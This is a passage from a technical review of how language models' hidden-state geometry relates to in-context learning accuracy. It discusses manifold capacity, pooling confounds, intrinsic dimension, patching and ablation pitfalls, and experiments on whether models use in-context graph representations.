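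$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*} .$$

If separating five classes takes 100 dimensions, the capacity is 5/100, or 0.05. If demonstrations rearrange the states so that 50 dimensions are enough, the capacity doubles to 0.10. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio for two classes, $2/D^*$, and complements it with linear classifiers trained on the same states.

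Xiong and colleagues calculate capacity with a formula from the same theory. Draw a random direction $g$ and find $v_c^*(g)$, the nearest vector that puts every state of class $c$ on the same side of a boundary. The inverse of the capacity is the average squared size of the correction:

$$\alpha_c^{-1} = \mathbb{E}_g\, \lVert v_c^*(g) - g \rVert^2 .$$

For a class with a single state, half of all random directions need no correction, and the others need an average squared correction of 1. The overall average is 1/2, so the capacity is 2. A wide cloud needs larger corrections, so it has a lower capacity. The capacities in the study's plots are only a few hundredths.

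The radius and dimension come from the anchor points, which are the points of a cloud that limit where the boundary can go. The radius measures how far the anchor points spread around the centre of the class, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread over. Before calculating them, the researchers subtract the common mean of both classes and divide each class by its centre's distance from that mean. The radius is therefore relative to this distance and can fall without the cloud shrinking. For example, a cloud with a spread of 2 and a centre at a distance of 1 has a radius of 2. If the centre moves out to a distance of 2 while the spread stays the same, the radius falls to 1.

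Kirsanov and colleagues define radius and dimension differently. Their radius is the largest distance between any two states in a class, and their dimension is the effective dimension of the class, so the numbers in the two studies are not comparable.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the distance between the class centres with the variation that could hide it. In the version that assumes one labelled example per class, it is

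$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{1}{2}\; \frac{\Delta^2 + b}{\sqrt{\,1/D_{\mathrm{eff}} + \Delta^2 (C_0 + C_1) + S\,}} .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the centres divided by the typical spread of one class, $b$ is zero when both classes have the same spread, and $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the average effective dimension of the two classes. $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the shares of each class's variance that lie along the line between the centres, and $S$ measures how much the main directions of the two classes overlap.

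If two equally wide clouds with $\Delta^2 = 0.25$ fill the same 50 dimensions evenly, including the line between their centres, then $1/D_{\mathrm{eff}}$, $C_0$, $C_1$ and $S$ are each 1/50, and the formula gives a ratio of 0.56. If the clouds fill 200 dimensions instead, the ratio rises to 1.12, because less of the variation lies along any one direction. A higher dimension therefore improves this ratio, but it lowers capacity at a fixed radius by making the clouds harder to separate, so theory alone doesn't settle whether accuracy should rise or fall with dimension.

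### The correlations with accuracy

For the directions that the models learned well, capacity and the signal-to-noise ratio rose with the number of examples, while radius and dimension fell. For the directions they learned badly, these measures barely changed or moved slightly the wrong way, even after hundreds of examples. Xiong and colleagues then correlated each measure with accuracy:

| Measure | Eight models, one dataset | Qwen3 4B, five datasets |
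|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Each correlation has the same sign in both columns but is much weaker in the second. Squaring the correlations shows that dimension accounts for 76% of the variation in accuracy in the first column and 34% in the second, while the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for 50% and 12%.

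In the first column, each data point is one combination of a model, a direction, a layer and a number of examples. In the second, a dataset takes the place of the model. All eight correlations are statistically significant at the 0.1% level, but the points are far from independent, which weakens this evidence. For example, the results after 200 and 201 examples come from the same prompts, with one sentence added.

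### Which simple learner the models resemble

Xiong and colleagues also asked what kind of learning rule would produce the models' answers. They gave six simple learners the same final-layer sentence states and the same labels, one after another, and compared each learner's predictions with those of the language model:

| Learner | What it stores or updates |
|---|---|
| Prototype | The centroid of each class so far |
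| Exemplar | Every earlier example, with closer ones counting more |
| Nearest neighbour | Every earlier example, but only the closest one counts |
| Online gradient descent | A linear boundary, adjusted after each error |
| Bayesian class means | An estimate of each class mean and its uncertainty |
| Kalman filter | A linear boundary and its uncertainty |

The prototype learner matched the language models best, across both models and datasets. Its lead is more convincing because the researchers fitted only the scale of its scores, which they did for every learner, whereas for the last three they could also choose the best of several variants. But in the study's plots the agreement ranges from about chance to roughly 70%, so the prototype learner is the best of six approximations but not a close one.

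Some of the other learners classified the sentences more accurately than the language model did using the same states, so the states contained information about the labels that the model didn't use. This is consistent with the gap between centroids and the output head in Llama 3 70B.

The comparison can't rule out every competing model. As examples accumulate, the Bayesian estimate of a class mean approaches the centroid, so the Bayesian and prototype learners should make nearly the same predictions late in a long prompt. The exemplar learner resembles the weighted vote of kernel regression, but Xiong and colleagues used a single fixed kernel width and compared whole final-layer states. Attention heads compare low-dimensional projections, so an exemplar learner with a learned projection might have done better.

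### How pooling can produce a correlation

Combining different conditions in one correlation is risky. Suppose that researchers measure the distance between the query state and the right answer in four groups of queries without demonstrations, and in four more with 16 demonstrations. These numbers are invented:

| Demonstrations | Distance and accuracy in each group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 0.45), (9, 0.55), (11, 0.45), (11, 0.55) | 0 |
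| 16 | (4, 0.75), (4, 0.85), (6, 0.75), (6, 0.85) | 0 |
| Both together | All eight pairs | −0.88 |

Within each condition, knowing the distance is no help in predicting accuracy. Over all eight groups the correlation is −0.88, because adding demonstrations lowers the average distance from 10 to 5 and raises the average accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8. The covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d, a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(d, a \mid c)\big]}_{\text{within conditions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[d \mid c],\, \mathbb{E}[a \mid c]\big)}_{\text{between conditions}} ,$$

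where $d$ is the distance, $a$ the accuracy and $c$ the condition. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is −0.375. Prompt length could shorten the distance while something else in the demonstrations improves the answers, and the pooled correlation would look exactly the same.

This example illustrates a risk, but it doesn't show that the results of Xiong and colleagues are affected by it. Their prompts for the first component and for the 512th have the same format and length and draw on the same pool of sentences, but only those for the first show a large change in geometry, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation. Task difficulty is harder to rule out. A high-variance direction may be easy to learn and may also produce well-separated classes at the final layer, even if the separation isn't what helps the model.

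Pooling datasets can also hide a relationship between capacity and accuracy. If one dataset has high capacity and low accuracy for reasons specific to it, adding it weakens the overall correlation, even if capacity predicts accuracy well within every dataset. This could partly explain the lower figures for the five datasets.

The usual remedy is to subtract each condition's average from both variables and correlate what remains. In the invented example, the remaining distances are ±1, the remaining accuracies are ±0.05, and the correlation is zero. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control to test how well geometry predicts whether an intervention on a model's activations will steer its behaviour. Across six models, capacity correlated with steerability at 0.54 to 0.73 after controlling for the layer, and at 0.41 to 0.70 after controlling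 for the dataset. Intrinsic dimension had much weaker correlations, between −0.02 and 0.30 after controlling for the layer. The check would work the same way for in-context accuracy.

### Similar accuracy with different geometry

Kirsanov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison within a single condition. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 synthetic sentences, half for demonstrations and half for testing. Each sentence had one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents.

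The researchers kept the number of demonstrations at five and varied the sentences. Accuracy on sentiment ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but the capacity of the query states at the final layer hardly changed. The five worst prompts had almost the same capacity as the five best at every layer, so capacity did not predict which prompts worked.

They attribute the failures to the output step, which doesn't use the separation. The scoring rule probably contributes too, because an answer counts as correct only if the label's first token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so a model can fail by producing a word that isn't a label. Xiong and colleagues compared only "0" and "1", which may be one reason capacity predicts accuracy so much better in their study.

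Ranking instructions, demonstrations and soft prompts by capacity would also give the wrong order of accuracy. An instruction that listed the categories gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations, but even a couple of demonstrations produced a higher capacity at the last token than the instruction did. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input, gave higher accuracy than demonstrations but a lower capacity.

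The researchers also swapped the labels consistently, so that joyful sentences had the label "Anger". The model did badly whether they scored its answers against the new labels or the original ones, yet the capacity at the last token was similar to that with ordinary labels. With letters as labels, the capacity there was much lower. But when the researchers averaged the states over the words of the test sentence, all three kinds of label gave nearly the same capacity. The sentence states seem to depend on which example sentences the model has read and hardly on their labels.

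Demonstrations of an unrelated task, labelling examples by topic, also made the sentiments easier to separate in the middle layers, though less than examples labelled by sentiment did. But at the last token in later layers, more topic examples made the sentiments harder to separate. A rise in capacity in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the task in the prompt.

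In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models until they were about as accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, as the original models with five demonstrations. With demonstrations, the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped the questions by subject. The match between groups and subjects, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.27 without demonstrations to 0.82 with five. The fine-tuned models instead grouped the questions more clearly by answer letter in the late layers. Models can evidently reach similar accuracy with quite different arrangements of their hidden states.

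### Why dimension is an unreliable predictor

Dimension had the strongest correlation with accuracy in the study by Xiong and colleagues, but other studies differ on whether the correlation is positive or negative. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2025) estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe where the states lie. Their estimator uses the ratio of each state's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours, which tends to be close to 1 in high dimensions.

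The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B between 0 and 20 demonstrations on three datasets. The dimension of the last-token states first rose with the number of demonstrations, then levelled off or fell. In five of the six experiments, it peaked at a number of demonstrations where accuracy was at or near its highest. The researchers suggest using this peak to decide how many demonstrations to include. Such agreement is easier to get than it sounds, because accuracy often levels off, leaving many numbers of demonstrations near the best.

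Janapati and Ji also checked whether the plateau came from reusing demonstrations across prompts, which would make the states artificially similar. The plateau remained when no two prompts shared a demonstration.

The rise with the first few demonstrations is in the dimension of all the query states together. Xiong and colleagues found a steady fall, but they estimated the dimension of each class separately, on sentence states and with up to 500 examples. Both results can hold, because the dimension of each class can fall while that of the whole set rises.

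Some conflicts are harder to explain by differences in definition. Janapati and Ji found that fine-tuned models were more accurate than models given demonstrations but generally had a lower dimension. Doimo and colleagues found that the dimension was higher after fine-tuning for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, with a peak of about 21 compared with 16.5 for five demonstrations. Both groups estimated the dimension of last-token states from distances between neighbours, but they used different estimators and fine-tuned for different lengths of time. Apparently, such choices can reverse the result.

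### Straighter trajectories

All of these measures compare different prompts at one position in the text. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, instead followed the hidden states from token to token within one prompt. If $x_k$ is the state at token $k$ in some layer and $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ is the step to the next token, the curvature at that point is the angle between neighbouring steps:

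$$c_k = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1} \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}\right) .$$

The angle is zero on a straight path. Straightening is the average angle over a sequence at the first layer minus the average at a later layer. If the average angle is 120 degrees at the first layer and 100 degrees at layer 20, the path has straightened by 20 degrees. The idea is that a model can predict the next step more easily on a straighter path.

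In the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, the path of representations straightened much more for ordinary prose than for text with shuffled tokens. The researchers then placed 36 words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. With more context, the model gave higher logits to neighbouring words, and the paths for new test sequences became straighter. Average straightening correlated at 0.87 with how far neighbours' logits exceeded those of other words, and at 0.99 with the neighbours' logits alone.

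These correlations come from only five points, one for each context length from 64 to 1,024 tokens. A correlation from so few points must exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.87 is not quite significant. Any quantity that grows steadily with context length would probably give a similar correlation. The study's other comparisons are better evidence. In a second kind of grid, the researchers left certain transitions out of the context, but the model still predicted them and its path through them became straighter, which memorising pairs of words can't explain.

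Few-shot prompts gave a different result. Hosseini and colleagues divided each example into the question, the formatting before the answer, and the answer. In the capital-naming task, the formatting tokens became steadily straighter with more examples, the question became less straight after the first example, and the answer showed no significant change. On riddles, the answer became less straight with eight examples. Averaging over the whole prompt could have hidden these differences, because the repeated template would have produced a rise in straightness unrelated to finding the answer.

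The analysis of few-shot tasks concentrated on prompts that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether right and wrong answers differ in straightness. It also covers only one family of models. But it shows that a measure can track predictions closely in one kind of context but not in another. The researchers recommend testing such measures on a diverse set of tasks.

### A design for validating a measure

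A good test holds the model, task, layer and number of demonstrations fixed and varies the choice of demonstrations, as Kirsanov and colleagues did. It should also vary their order, which affects the similarity between query states. For each set of demonstrations, the researcher records the geometry and the accuracy over the same queries.

Such a test needs enough queries to measure accuracy precisely. With 100 queries and an accuracy near 50%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true accuracies of different demonstration sets also have a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the observed variance is noise, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57. A weak correlation within a condition can therefore result from noisy accuracy measurements.

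Another way to hold the task fixed is to compare successful and unsuccessful runs. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) sorts sessions of one learning task by whether the model's answers show inference. Both groups must beat chance on the last trials before a rule change or on similar baseline trials, but only one group beats chance on the trials that require inference. Since both groups do the same task, the task can't explain any difference in geometry between them.

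Another test is to vary the model while keeping the prompts the same. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) compares training checkpoints of OLMo-7B. It measures how well a nearest-neighbour classifier can identify the task from the hidden states and relates this to in-context accuracy. Both may simply improve with training, so it would help to check whether a large change in one between neighbouring checkpoints goes with a large change in the other.

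Changing the prompt helps to rule out particular explanations:

| Prompt | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of the same length | The geometry changes because the prompt is longer |
| Demonstrations of another task with similar sentences | The model benefits from reading similar sentences, whatever their labels |
| Demonstrations with randomly shuffled labels | The geometry doesn't depend on the link between inputs and labels |
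| Demonstrations with consistently swapped labels | The query state follows the usual meaning of a label and ignores the one in the prompt |
| Symbols in place of label words | The measure depends on how familiar the label words are |

If irrelevant text moves the query state as far towards the right answer as real demonstrations do but leaves accuracy unchanged, the distance does not measure learning. When the labels are swapped, class separation can stay the same whether or not the model follows the swap, so only a measure that refers to particular labels, such as the logit margin, can show whether it does.

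The researcher should choose the layer, the distance and any corrections on one set of tasks and models, then test them unchanged on others. Suppose a researcher tests four measures at 32 layers on 30 sets of demonstrations, and none of the measures has any real relation to accuracy. If the 128 correlations were independent, the largest absolute correlation would typically be about 0.5. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the largest would be lower in practice, but it could still be mistaken for a real relation. Testing the chosen measure on a held-out dataset removes the bias from picking the best result. Leaving out whole datasets and model families is a stricter test than leaving out individual queries, because queries from one dataset share the same labels and format.

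Finally, the geometry has to compete with the model's output confidence, such as the probability of its chosen label or the size of the margin between its top two labels. Confidence costs almost nothing to compute. One can fit a logistic model for whether an answer is correct:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = a_c + \beta\, g + \gamma\, q ,$$

where $g$ is the geometric measure, $q$ is the confidence and $a_c$ is a separate constant for each condition. The constants absorb the differences between conditions, so $\beta$ reflects what the geometry adds within a condition once the confidence is known. On new conditions, the researcher needs some labelled queries to estimate the constants, or can use a single constant for all of them. If predictions with $g$ are no better there than predictions without it, the measure might still help to explain the model, but it adds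 nothing as a predictor.

Comparing distance with confidence is fair only if neither predictor uses the correct label. Unlike confidence, the distance to the right answer does use it. The margin between the right label and the wrong one would be even worse, since its sign already gives the result. A fair geometric measure would be the gap between the query state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest centroids, which a researcher can calculate without knowing the answer. If that gap at a middle layer predicted errors as well as the final confidence does, it would be a useful early sign of whether the demonstrations had worked.

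Few studies combine several of these checks, but *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) comes closer than most. It gives language models sequences from hidden Markov models and predicts in advance that the language models' hidden states should represent the probability of each state of the Markov process given the sequence so far. The language models' predictions were close to the best possible, linear classifiers recovered the expected geometry far better than they did in control conditions, and changing the relevant part of the language models' hidden states influenced their predictions.

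## Testing whether the geometry causes the answer

A distance can predict a model's accuracy even if the model never uses it. Suppose a layer stores the sentiment of a review in two coordinates, and later layers use only the first. Distances along the second coordinate would predict the answers just as well, but changing that coordinate would not affect them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert in a given context if someone can decode it there but it plays no causal role in the model's response, and deployable otherwise. To find out whether a representation is inert or deployable, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

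### Moving the query state by a graded amount

For film reviews, one can take the query states at a middle layer, estimate the centroids of positive and negative queries from separate data, and move each state along the line between them:

$$h(\alpha) = h + \alpha\,(c_{\text{positive}} - c_{\text{negative}}) .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ moves the state towards the positive side by half the distance between the centroids, and $\alpha = -0.5$ moves it equally far the other way. The researcher then runs the later layers as usual and records the margin of "positive" over "negative". Replacing the state with a centroid would be a cruder test, because it would also erase the state's other information about the review.

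The researcher should predict the result before running the test, and can do so from unmodified queries. Suppose the centroids are 4 units apart and, among queries with the same number of demonstrations, the margin rises by 0.8 for each unit along the line. A move with $\alpha = 0.5$ covers 2 units, so it should raise the margin by 1.6. The model's answer should then change for a query with a margin of −1 but not for one with a margin of −3. If the margin rises by only 0.2, most of the original relationship probably came from something else that differs between the queries.

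A complementary test starts from the few-shot run and moves the state back to its zero-shot position along the same line. If the demonstrations still improve the answer as much as before, the movement wasn't necessary for the improvement.

Both tests need controls:

| Control | Expected result if the line carries sentiment |
|---|---|
| The reverse move | The margin changes by about as much in the opposite direction |
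| A random direction of equal length | Little change |
| The difference between two states of the same class, scaled to equal length | Little change |
| A direction that separates the same reviews by topic | Answers about topic change, and answers about sentiment don't |
| The same move on unrelated text | The model predicts the text about as well as before |

Random directions are the weakest control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed direction, so it barely affects the components that later layers use. The difference between two real states is a stronger control because it follows directions in which the states vary.

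### Ablations and states outside the normal range

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component or direction, but it can also damage the model in general, as removing random heads did in the smaller models that Yang and colleagues tested. Here too, it helps to compare the results with random removals of equal size and to replace activations with their averages rather than zeros.

Ablation can also miss a component that the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and colleagues that removing one component can cause later, normally inactive ones to take over. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the removed component was irrelevant.

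Patching has a different weakness, which is that it can create states no prompt would produce. Suppose two coordinates always agree, so that positive states are at (1, 1) and negative states are at (−1, −1). Patching only the first coordinate of a negative state gives (1, −1). The later layers never received such a state in training, so their response may reveal little about how they normally work. A researcher can check for this by comparing the coordinates of patched and unmodified states, both separately and in combination.

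### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues identified a more specific problem with subspace patching, which replaces only the part of a state that lies along certain directions. For example, a positive review might have the state (1, 0) and a negative one (−1, 0). The first coordinate differs between them, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it's zero for both.

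Now patch the negative state along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two states differ by $\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\, v = (1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1) .$$

The patch has raised the second coordinate from 0 to 1 and changed the answer. Replacing the whole state with (1, 0) would have left the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged. The patch makes the direction $v$ seem to carry the sentiment because it uses a difference that has no effect on the model's answer to activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

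Makelov and colleagues found this problem in a task where a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the intended answer. The direction it found in one MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that directions in the residual stream, which include those of query states, are less prone to this problem, and they found one there that passed further tests.

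Patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ raises the second coordinate by 1, and patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 1, so we can also describe the layer as containing two directions that both carry the sentiment and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs could exist but find them implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need one. Wu and colleagues dispute the illusion interpretation in a 2024 reply. We can't settle by algebra whether two effects that always cancel count as use, but under either description the layer as a whole doesn't affect the answer.

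Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this is an extreme case of a general pattern. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the output, so that a small change $x$ in the state changes the output by $w \cdot x$. For small changes, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta) .$$

Summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, the largest possible effect of one direction is

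$$\max_d e(d) \approx \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\, \frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2} ,$$

while the whole state has the effect $\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\theta$. With $\cos\theta = 0.2$, the best direction has three times the effect of the whole state. With $\cos\theta = 0$, the whole state has no effect and the best direction still has one, as in the example above.

Such ratios occur in practice. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS learned a direction at the last state before the output. Intervening on that direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual DAS loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, so it came largely from the training objective.

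This is a reason to base a distance measure on a direction fixed in advance, for example from centroids, rather than one trained to change the answer. Patching the whole few-shot query state into the zero-shot run also provides a useful reference. At the last layer, this patch reproduces the few-shot answer exactly. At a middle layer it may not, because later layers also read the other tokens. If a single direction has a larger effect at a middle layer than the whole state does, that isn't stronger evidence that the direction carries the task.

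### Words on an unfamiliar graph

One line of experiments separates what a model represents from what it uses. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk on the grid, which is a list where each word is a neighbour of the one before. The model could not have learned this arrangement in training.

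For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. After about 1,400 tokens of context, the averages at layer 26 formed a slightly distorted picture of the grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation. The researchers got similar results with words arranged on a ring and on a hexagonal lattice.

Dirichlet energy measures this match by adding up the squared distances between neighbours. With $A_{ij} = 1$ if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ for the average state of word $i$,

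$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 , \qquad E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{E}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2} .$$

A low energy means that neighbours have similar states. The raw energy also falls if all states shrink or collapse to one point, which is why Lepori and colleagues use the normalised version. They also use distance correlation, which here means the correlation between the Euclidean distances among the states and the number of steps between the words on the graph. (Statisticians use the same name for a different measure.)

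Take three words on a line, apple – sand – milk, so that "apple" and "milk" are two steps apart. A model might at first place the two foods close together and later learn the line:

| Arrangement | States of apple, sand, milk | Raw energy | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By ordinary meaning | (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 0) | 50 | 0.96 | −0.94 |
| Along the line | (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) | 16 | 0.33 | 1 |
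| Along a bent line | (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) | 16 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the first row, the squared distances are 16 and 9 for the neighbouring pairs and 1 for the third pair, so the normalised energy is 25/26. The raw energy is 50 because the sum counts each pair in both orders. The last two rows have the same raw energy and distance correlation but different normalised energies, so it's worth reporting more than one measure. Normalised energies from different graphs aren't comparable. If all states were equally far apart, the value would be 0.67 for these three words but 0.20 for the four-by-four grid, where only 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours.

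In Park and colleagues' experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. But both change with the length of the context, so the order of events doesn't show that one causes the other. They also ran a preliminary intervention on 1,000 contexts. They changed the last word's state along its two or three main directions to match the average position of a different word, then checked whether the top prediction was a neighbour of that other word:

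| Change to the last word's state | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three directions | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| Null intervention | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

This is good evidence that the model uses the position to predict the next word. The gain from a third direction shows that the two-dimensional description was incomplete, and many predictions still did not follow the move.

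The directions relevant to the answer aren't always the main ones in the representation. In one experiment, the prompt put the days of the week in a new circular order. The two main directions still showed the ordinary week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. But the model followed the new order once it had enough context. A distance computed over the whole state would have mostly measured the ordinary meanings of the words.

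*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, which studies hidden Markov models, used a more demanding control than a random vector: an unrelated point that was itself a valid set of probabilities. Patching and steering the part of the model's state that represents the probabilities kept its predictions about as good as those of the unmodified model, while substituting the unrelated point made them much worse. Since both interventions change the same subspace, the damage probably comes from the wrong content and not just from disturbing the subspace.

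### Representations that models fail to use

In both those experiments, the model used the representation immediately to predict the next token. Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could also use the graph later in the prompt. They studied Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, on lines of 16 or 25 words and on four-by-four and five-by-five grids.

In their first task, the model had to continue a random walk. The walk was either at the start of the model's reply, with the next word following directly, or in the user's message, with several formatting tokens in between. Models reliably gave a valid next word in the first case and struggled in the second. Energy and distance correlation were about the same in both, and if anything slightly better where the models struggled. So the geometry measured at the walk couldn't have predicted which prompts would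 work.

The second task, adaptive world modelling, added pairs of words after the walk. Each pair followed a rule such as "two steps down the grid", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. All four models did poorly, and their best results were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid with one-step and two-step rules.

Even 40% is close to what simple guessing strategies achieve. For a one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk gives 33.3% on this grid. For the two-step rule, the grid has only eight pairs, and each word belongs to exactly one of them. Six example pairs and the query use 13 of the 16 words, so a model that avoids repeating words has a one-in-three chance of being right without knowing the grid.

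When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The words' states also matched the graph less well in the example pairs than in the walk. The model seems to have formed the map during the walk without fully carrying it over to the example pairs, where it needed it.

The researchers also tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid, so they too could learn the rule.

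Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared behaviour with geometry without intervening on the hidden states. A model might fail because it doesn't recognise that the pairs refer to the walk. They tried to rule this out by including three worked examples in the prompt, all with the same words in the same places, but performance remained poor.

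### Demonstrations that bring a representation into use

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) extended the same task with demonstrations, each a complete solved problem with its own random walk, example pairs and answer. The demonstrations used the same kind of graph as the query but different fruit names, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier problem.

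The experiment used Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of grid, with 300 queries each and up to 32 demonstrations. The final problem was identical in every condition. Adding demonstrations improved accuracy for every model and grid, though the gains shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. Demonstrations from other kinds of grid also improved accuracy.

Part of the gain came from elimination. The Qwen3 models had evidently learned from the demonstrations to avoid words that the example pairs had already used, because they were almost as accurate when the researchers shuffled the walk in the final problem, which destroyed its information about neighbours. But elimination can't explain the whole gain. Among answers from the three remaining words, accuracy with demonstrations was above the one third expected from guessing, and three closed models did clearly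 better with the real walk than with the shuffled one. One of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations.

The improvement did not come from a better map. Normalised energy at the walk hardly changed with the number of demonstrations, and neither did the accuracy of a probe that predicted which words were neighbours. The probe projects the states into two dimensions (four for one of the grids) and predicts that words are neighbours if their projections $z_u$ and $z_v$ are close:

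$$p_{uv} = \sigma\big(\beta - \lVert z_u - z_v \rVert^2\big) ,$$

where $\beta$ is a trained constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

However, the directions that the probe used did change. The researchers measured the overlap between the subspaces of two probes,

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Pi\, \Pi')}{r} ,$$

where $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$ project onto the two subspaces and $r$ is their dimension. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are results for the final layer of the 4-billion-parameter model on the four-by-four grid, with 0.5 as chance for the probe score:

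| Probe trained with | Tested with | Probe score | Overlap between the two conditions' subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | No demonstrations | 0.76 | – |
| 16 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 0.74 | – |
| No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 16 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Most of the change happens between 0 and 16 demonstrations. The change is incomplete, since the planes still overlap more than the roughly 0.0008 expected of two random planes in this model's 2,560 dimensions, and the transferred probe still scores well above chance.

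Matsutani and colleagues also define a shot vector, the average difference between the few-shot and zero-shot states of the words in the final walk:

$$v_{\text{shot}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^{\text{few-shot}} - h_i^{\text{zero-shot}}\right) .$$

The shot vector differs from a task vector, which comes from the token just before the answer, and the two are nearly perpendicular. The shot vector is also nearly perpendicular to the probe's subspace, but this is expected in so many dimensions, where a random vector would make an angle of about 88 degrees with a plane.

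The shot vector shifts every state equally, so it leaves the differences between states unchanged and can't by itself affect the energy, the distance correlation or the probe. The drop in the transferred probe's score must come from other changes. The shift could still affect the answer if it changes what later layers compute, as task vectors do. To test this, one could add the shot vector to the zero-shot states and see whether accuracy rises. Matsutani and colleagues claim only that the shift is associated with greater use of the map.

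For causal evidence, they removed the probe's subspace from the states of the final walk at every layer, training a new probe and repeating the removal up to 20 times. As a control, they removed an equally large component in random perpendicular directions. These are the average reductions in the log probability of the right answer for the 4-billion-parameter model on the four-by-four grid:

| Removed from the states | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
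|---|---|---|
| Graph subspace | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random subspace | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Removing the graph subspace did less harm than removing random directions when there were no demonstrations, but more harm when there were 16. The harm from removing the graph subspace, relative to removing random directions, increased in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the increase was significant in 12.

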